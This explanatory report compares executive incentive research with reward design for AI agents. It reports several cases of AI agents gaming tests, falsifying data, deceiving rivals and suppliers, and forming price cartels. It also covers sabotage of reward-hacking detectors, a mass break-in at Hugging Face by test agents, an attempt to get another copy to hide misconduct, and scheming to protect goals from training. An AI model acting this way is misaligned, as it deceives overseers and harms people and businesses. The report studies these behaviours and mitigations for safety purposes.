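Favouring the best results preserved variety in one study and destroyed it in the other because the two studies define the best results differently. TailRL compares attempts at the same problem, so the best results are rare successes. RiskPO compares bundles of different questions, and the best results tend to come from questions the model can already answer. When the reward is simply right or wrong, TailRL weights each question by 1 divided by the model's chance of answering it correctly, so it also concentrates on hard questions. The terms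 "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" therefore describe what a training method does only if it is clear which outcomes the method compares.

### Few tests with agents in contests

All of these experiments use maths problems, programs or other tasks with a checkable answer. Few experiments appear to give language-model agents option-like pay, a profit target or a prize for finishing first. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) notes that tests of incentive design in live arenas, where many such agents interact, are rare. It studies an arena whose operators changed several rules at nearly the same time during the first nine days, so it can't separate the effects of the changes.

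The closest thing to a tournament is the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models race to develop AI. In each round, a player chooses a safe or unsafe move. An unsafe move always brings more progress and a higher immediate payoff, but it raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback at the end. In a theoretical version with a population of competing strategies, when the maximum setback risk is 10 percent, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, to start safe and then copy. The study found that leading language models followed more extreme strategies than people did, and that people varied more in how they played.

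The models in this game responded to written instructions and weren't trained on the game's payoffs, so their play doesn't show what a winner-takes-all reward would teach them. A direct test could borrow the design of the lemonade-stand experiment. Researchers would train copies of one model to run the same simulated business, rewarding some for profit, some for reaching a profit target and some for finishing ahead of their rivals, and then compare how widely each group's profits varied.

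## Do AI agents game the outcomes they are rewarded on?

An AI agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the job any better. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Staff at Computer Associates did much the same when they kept the books open until revenue reached its target.

### Three kinds of gaming

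An agent may exploit a flaw in how it is scored. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, gave software tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model extracted hidden source code that showed one task's expected answer. An answer obtained that way can pass even if the model can't solve the problem.

An agent may also falsify the data behind its score. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, asked the model MiniMax-M2.7 to recruit patients for a simulated clinical trial that needed at least 50 eligible patients a day. The database held 30 patients whose lab results met the limit of 10.0 and 25 whose results were 10.5. The model treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors, with no evidence for this in the records, and replaced them with invented values between 5.1 and 7.5.

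An agent may also harm other people to get a better result, even when the score measures that result correctly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulated vending-machine business run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, make him dependent on its stock and then dictate his prices. A more accurate score wouldn't prevent this, because the extra profit would be real.

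### How training can reward cheating

Developers often train a coding model by running each program it writes against tests and rewarding the model if the program passes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a coding environment with a deliberate flaw that lets a program replace the function that checks it, so a cheating program can earn the same reward as a correct one.

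GRPO, the training method described earlier, therefore reinforces a successful cheat as strongly as a correct answer to the same problem. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, training reinforces only the successful cheats.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did much worse on tests of other misconduct that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned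 about hiding its aims. After safety training on ordinary chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent.

The experiment shows what may happen once a model has learned to cheat. It can't show how often a model would discover cheating by itself, because the researchers told this one how to do it.

A separate OpenAI experiment found a weaker effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 invented examples of code that cheated its tests. Neither this model nor a version trained on honest code showed misconduct on the study's main measure, but the cheating version had more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters. The difference from Anthropic's result might be partly because GPT-4o copied written examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned through its own attempts that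 cheating was rewarded.

### Winning customers and votes

Rewards based on an audience's approval can also encourage deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that people would prefer. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real electronics product listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, compared the pitches, and El and Zou trained the model on the one most of them chose. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with political campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

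GPT-4o then checked the new messages for false claims. The table shows the results with text feedback. A model that was no more persuasive after training would win 50 percent of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
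| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch described soft, flexible silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the detail was invented. Real customers can return a product or complain, so the experiment left out some of the consequences of lying.

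The models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful, but many of the changes were small. The number of Qwen's sales pitches with false claims rose by 40 percent, which is only about four more pitches in 1,024. The number of its social media posts with false claims rose much more, from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so a model can win an audience without lying more. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

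El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. El and Zou also showed the Llama model's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training against simulated customers therefore made the model somewhat more persuasive to real people.

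### Running a business for profit

Larger models can show similar behaviour without any extra training. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. It tries to end up with as much money as possible, and a model's score is the average it ends with over five runs.

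Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete. In its latest test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

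Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. It broke a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about the breach for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

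More broken agreements don't always mean more harm. An agent that secretly undercuts a price-fixing agreement deceives its rivals, but customers pay less. The agreements themselves harm customers, and Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations at Andon Labs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but earned less. This suggests misconduct is profitable in the simulation. However, the models differ in many ways, and Andon Labs did not vary the reward while keeping the model the same, so the comparison can't show that the profit goal caused the misconduct.

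These results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's audit, which found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, as TechFeed noted. The findings may differ because the audit and the vending test put the model in different situations. A model might also treat the simulated business as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. That is a good reason not to dismiss the results, though it doesn't show that Opus 5 would treat real competitors the same way.

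### Did the instructions invite it?

Li and colleagues tested whether agents cheat to reach a target only because they were told to reach it. They wrote two versions of each of their 40 scenarios. One ordered the agent to make sure it reached the target, and the other only stated the target and why it mattered. Both versions gave the agent the same files and tools, and the same ethical or legal rules in its instructions. Four AI models judged each run, and the researchers counted it as misconduct if the agent had intentionally broken the rules to reach the target.

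Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 43.8 percent, GPT-5.5 in 21.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of 80. Across all 12 models, the rate was about 34 percent when the agent had a direct order and 29 percent when it had only a target, so the order explains only a small part of the misconduct. In 30 of the 473 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rules only in the run without a direct order.

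The agents could usually recognize their misconduct as unethical. When Li and colleagues later asked the same models to judge what they had done, the models classified it as unethical in 247 of 298 cases.

The setting made a much larger difference. The agents manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when they were preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent when they were preparing an application to renew a research grant, although the work was nearly the same. An average rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. Li and colleagues also deliberately built loopholes into some of the scenarios, and no person checked the AI judges' scores. They warned that their figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

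The rate did not reliably fall in newer models. It rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 percent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. In the seven other model families, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Opus 4.7's clean record is surprising because Andon Labs had found the same model deceptive in its vending test. Li and colleagues told the agent which rules it had to follow, while the vending test rewards only money. A model may follow stated rules more reliably than it avoids misconduct that nobody mentioned, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

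### How cheating distorts the test

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
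|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating gives three successes in six, or 50 percent, but that rate is based on fewer tasks, which may be easier or harder than the ones it cheated on. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

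METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can make a model look less capable than it is, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for skill at fooling the test. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

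GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Some of that could come from the test, since METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. The figures also include only the cheating METR noticed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

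OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. They were in a similar position to the executive whose target is out of reach, who no longer gains anything from honest work. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had solved the task, and put a lot of work into making their cheating look legitimate.

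The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and some of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

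The incident is strong evidence that agents also game scores outside harmless simulations, because the company they attacked was real. It is weaker evidence about agents doing office work, because these agents' job was to break into software and OpenAI's plan to contain them had failed.

### What reduces gaming?

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with five models playing three puzzle games, each with a hidden solution and a flaw in its rules. Some agents received only the rules, some were also told to follow them, and others were explicitly forbidden to cheat. The pressure to win also varied, from a simple request to a threat to replace the agent if it lost. Models sometimes cheated even when the instructions banned it.

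A less obvious remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is wanted or acceptable, and leave out that instruction when people use it. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when someone asks it to, instead of in general.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on examples of cheating. The model cheated less and solved more problems correctly when trained with the instruction than without it. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, which suggests that the instruction's meaning matters. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two other small models cheated almost every time while the instruction was present and almost never once it was removed.

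MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried this remedy at Anthropic. Their model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases during training, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. They also reduced this misconduct by preventing the cheating and by using more varied situations in safety training.

Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Andon Labs still found that both models behaved deceptively in its vending test. The prompting may still have worked, because an instruction about cheating on code doesn't necessarily affect how a model treats its competitors.

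The protection has other gaps. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites research that found only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It also cites a finding that statements worded like the training instruction can trigger misconduct even when they mean the opposite, so a user could bring back the unwanted behaviour by accident.

Li and colleagues recommended training agents to treat ethical and legal rules as limits on what they may do, rather than as penalties to weigh against the reward. They didn't test this, but Opus 4.7's results suggest that very low rates of misconduct are possible, at least when the rules are explicit.

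A drop in detected cheating is hard to interpret because the model might have learned to hide its cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. It attributed this partly to OpenAI's decision not to penalize the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since such penalties could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct. OpenAI had already reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

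## Which findings about executives apply to AI agents?

Executives have manipulated the measures that determine their pay, much as AI agents have gamed their scores. The two could still differ in other ways, because an executive has savings, a career and plans of her own. Well before today's agents existed, economists and AI researchers were arguing about how far the comparison holds.

### Reward as an incomplete contract

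A complete contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one for a chief executive, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that nobody can write one for an AI system either. A reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour, has gaps for much the same reasons as a contract. Its designers can't foresee every situation, covering more cases costs money, and they can't measure everything they care about. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

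Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks to analyze AI agents. Developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. They may do best to reward speed less than they could, so that the car doesn't learn to ignore other drivers.

Another suggestion was to "sell the firm to the agent". A system that tags photos on a social network, for example, would be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue as well as for accurate tags. Executives' shares are meant to work in a similar way. A broad measure makes it harder to gain by neglecting things a narrower one would miss, but the vesting studies suggest that executives paid in shares still time news and investment to suit their own share sales.

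Human contracts also rely on unwritten rules. If a company pays someone for each box she moves across a room and a vase is in her way, she walks around it because she expects blame or a bill if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems will need some way to consult laws and customs that their reward doesn't include. But knowing the rules may not be enough, since some models in Li and colleagues' tests broke rules they had been given.

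Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that people bring their own interests to a job, while designers choose an AI system's goal, which could in principle prevent any conflict between them. But they argued that a conflict appears as soon as the reward differs from what the designers want, because the system acts on the reward it has.

More recent work extends the comparison to language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every prompt. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the same economics applies when one AI agent delegates work to another, because the second may have different goals and know things the first doesn't.

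### Do economists' models carry over?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems gain influence by gaming whatever standard people apply to them, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their employers. In that literature, agents typically gain something because employers can't watch them closely, but the gain is modest.

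Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents also betray their employers when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuse, and Armstrong doubted that we can count on them to control powerful AI.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that existing models provide little evidence either way about AI risk. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so these models can't show how likely an unforeseen disaster is. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results completely.

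Hanson answered that critics can make the same complaint about assumptions in any field. He added that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why. Another commenter argued that it matters less than it seems that the literature assumes contracts are enforceable, because an AI system's contract is its own motivation. This argument holds only if training produces the motivation the system's designers intended.

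The research on executives supports Carlier and Davidson's point about assumptions, because researchers couldn't establish from theory even whether an extra option makes an executive take more or less risk. It is therefore safer to check, for each finding, whether the conditions behind it hold for an AI agent.

### What each finding depends on

| Finding about executives | What it requires | Does this hold for an AI agent? |
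|---|---|---|
| Options far in the money can make executives cautious | Dislike of risk and personal wealth to protect | Usually not |
| Results bunch just above a target | A reward that jumps at a threshold | Yes, with pass/fail scoring |
| Executives adjust accruals and tax estimates | Some control over the reported figures | Yes, if the agent can change the data or tests behind its score |
| Companies backdated option grants | Control over records after the event | Only if the agent can write or edit its own records |
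| Executives time news around grants and sales | Knowing when others will judge the result, and having news to hold back or release | Possibly, for an agent that reports on its own business |
| Expecting a lower strike price can encourage gambles | A board that resets targets, and an executive who benefits from both the gamble and the reset | Only if the same reward covers the failure and the reset |
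| Pay for luck may help keep executives | Better offers from other employers | No |

The magnification effect has no equivalent in standard reinforcement learning, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best on average. The agent also has no savings outside the task.

AI systems can still behave cautiously for other reasons, as the model that learned to copy slow programs did. An agent running a business for a simulated year also has something like wealth to protect if running out of money early would stop it from earning more.

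The findings about manipulation are the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because training can reinforce a successful cheat even if the agent isn't greedy or afraid of anything. Reward-hacking experiments already provide direct evidence for some of them. The lesson of the two-day reporting rule probably carries over too. If a separate system records an agent's actions as they happen, the agent can't choose a better date later.

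Whether the findings about resets apply depends on how the agent is rewarded. Suppose an agent fails a test and its developers make the next one easier. If training scores each attempt separately, the easier test adds nothing to the reward for the failed attempt, so the agent doesn't learn to fail on purpose. An executive, by contrast, holds the same options before and after a repricing. An agent would be in the same position if it ran a business for a year, earned a single reward for the whole year and had its targets lowered after a bad quarter.

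Training with GRPO filters out some luck because a model gains nothing from being given an easy problem. Boards mostly failed to filter luck out of executive pay. But if an agent runs a real shop, the effects of a busy street or a warm summer can still look like skill unless the agent is compared with others facing the same conditions.

### Scoring an agent before the results are in

Companies want agents that can pursue results over months or years, but developers usually can't wait that long to score them. Suppose an agent runs a vending-machine business, and its reward is the bank balance after 90 days. On day 85 it could spend $500 on servicing that would prevent $900 of losses over the following months. Skipping it raises the agent's score by $500, so training makes skipping more likely. An executive who postpones research before her shares vest makes the same choice. If the agent can't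 tell how close day 90 is, it can't skip servicing only at the end, though it may learn to do less of it throughout.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers another approach, in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. The overseer's forecast then plays the role of the share price, which also reflects guesses about the future. If the forecasts are good enough, the model may get the most reward by pursuing long-term profit. Otherwise, it may learn to do whatever impresses the overseer.

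To explain what training can and can't teach, Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to June and nothing after June affects it, an episode can last at most six months, and it can be much shorter.

The period over which training counts an agent's reward may also differ from the one developers have in mind. Suppose an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents that always gave would receive 10 points a day, compared with 1 if they always took. But in a 2020 test of this kind by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents trained with a standard method learned to take, because their training counted each day separately.

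A beyond-episode goal is a concern for outcomes later than the episode. Carlsmith describes several ways in which one could arise:

- **By accident.** A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible for all time. Both goals earn the same reward, and training might happen to favour the second because it is simpler.
- **Through lax training.** A goal that earns slightly less reward could survive if training doesn't push hard for the maximum. Carlsmith compares this to a company whose staff need to make a profit only some of the time.
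- **By design.** Developers who want a long-term planner may look for short-term rewards that produce one.

A model with such a goal, and enough understanding of its situation, might try to score well so that training doesn't change the goal and the model can pursue it later. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the aim is to gain power. He compares it to someone whose employer has connected her brain to a machine that adjusts it to make her a better engineer. She would rather compose music, so she works hard at engineering to keep the machine from changing what she wants.

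The vesting studies are weak evidence about any of this. They suggest that people neglect later results when their reward depends on an earlier date, which supports the worry about the 90-day score. But the executives already cared about their future wealth, and the vesting date affected only which actions would increase it. None of the studies examined whether a pay schedule can give someone a new long-term goal, whereas training can change what a model pursues.

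Longer horizons may carry a different risk for AI agents than for executives. Delaying an executive's pay gives her more reason to care about the company's future. Lengthening an agent's episode should likewise make it less short-sighted, but Carlsmith notes that a model with a long episode could seek power or pretend to share its developers' aims even if it cared about nothing after the episode ended.

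### Does the agent want its reward?

Executives understand their contracts and want the money, but a model may never come to care about the reward that shapes it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The system learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, so the reward shaped its behaviour without becoming its aim. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but most people don't make that their goal.

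Even an AI agent that cheats on its tests may have learned only that a certain trick works, and need not prefer a high score to a finished task. This is a strong objection to treating AI agents like executives. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a dispute over whether reward becomes an agent's goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the assumptions needed for this would rarely hold for future systems, and the writer Gwern replied that reward is the goal for a broad range of training algorithms.

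The objection matters more for some findings than for others. A model can learn to cheat to reach a threshold without any concept of reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. But it would probably have to anticipate the reward and act on that expectation to time news around a scoring date it had not seen in training.

Language models may be more likely to do this than the coin-collecting system, because the text they learn from includes descriptions of how developers train AI. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the written reasoning of its model o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. The share of conduct test runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no such tests. The model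 also wrote more about graders and monitoring, even in tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. But OpenAI couldn't tell from this reasoning why the model sometimes misbehaved.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader, the program that scores its work, change what it does. The researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in the same training and made two copies of each. Invented documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They taught the other copy that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often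 each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward. The same was true of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less.

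Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. In the same kind of test, it raised the effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results make the comparison with executives more plausible, because the late version of o3 acted on what it expected the grader to reward. But the trend was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The invented documents may also have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. None of the o3 versions had gone through safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released.

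OpenAI reported that after safety training, o3 reasoned less about how people would judge or monitor it in one test and more in another. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test where a high score could lead developers to withhold the model from use, the reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI couldn't yet say whether the model improved in the first test because it had better motives or because it no longer wrote its reasoning down. In a sample of real ChatGPT use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03 percent of the model's turns.

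Even a model that clearly pursues reward may want it only as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares two employees who both work for good performance reviews, one because she enjoys them and the other because she wants a raise to buy a nicer house. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these motives. An executive resembles the second employee, since she wants the money for what it can buy, and she would lose interest in the share price once she had sold her shares. Similarly, a model that sought reward only to protect another goal would have no reason to please its graders once they could no longer affect that goal.
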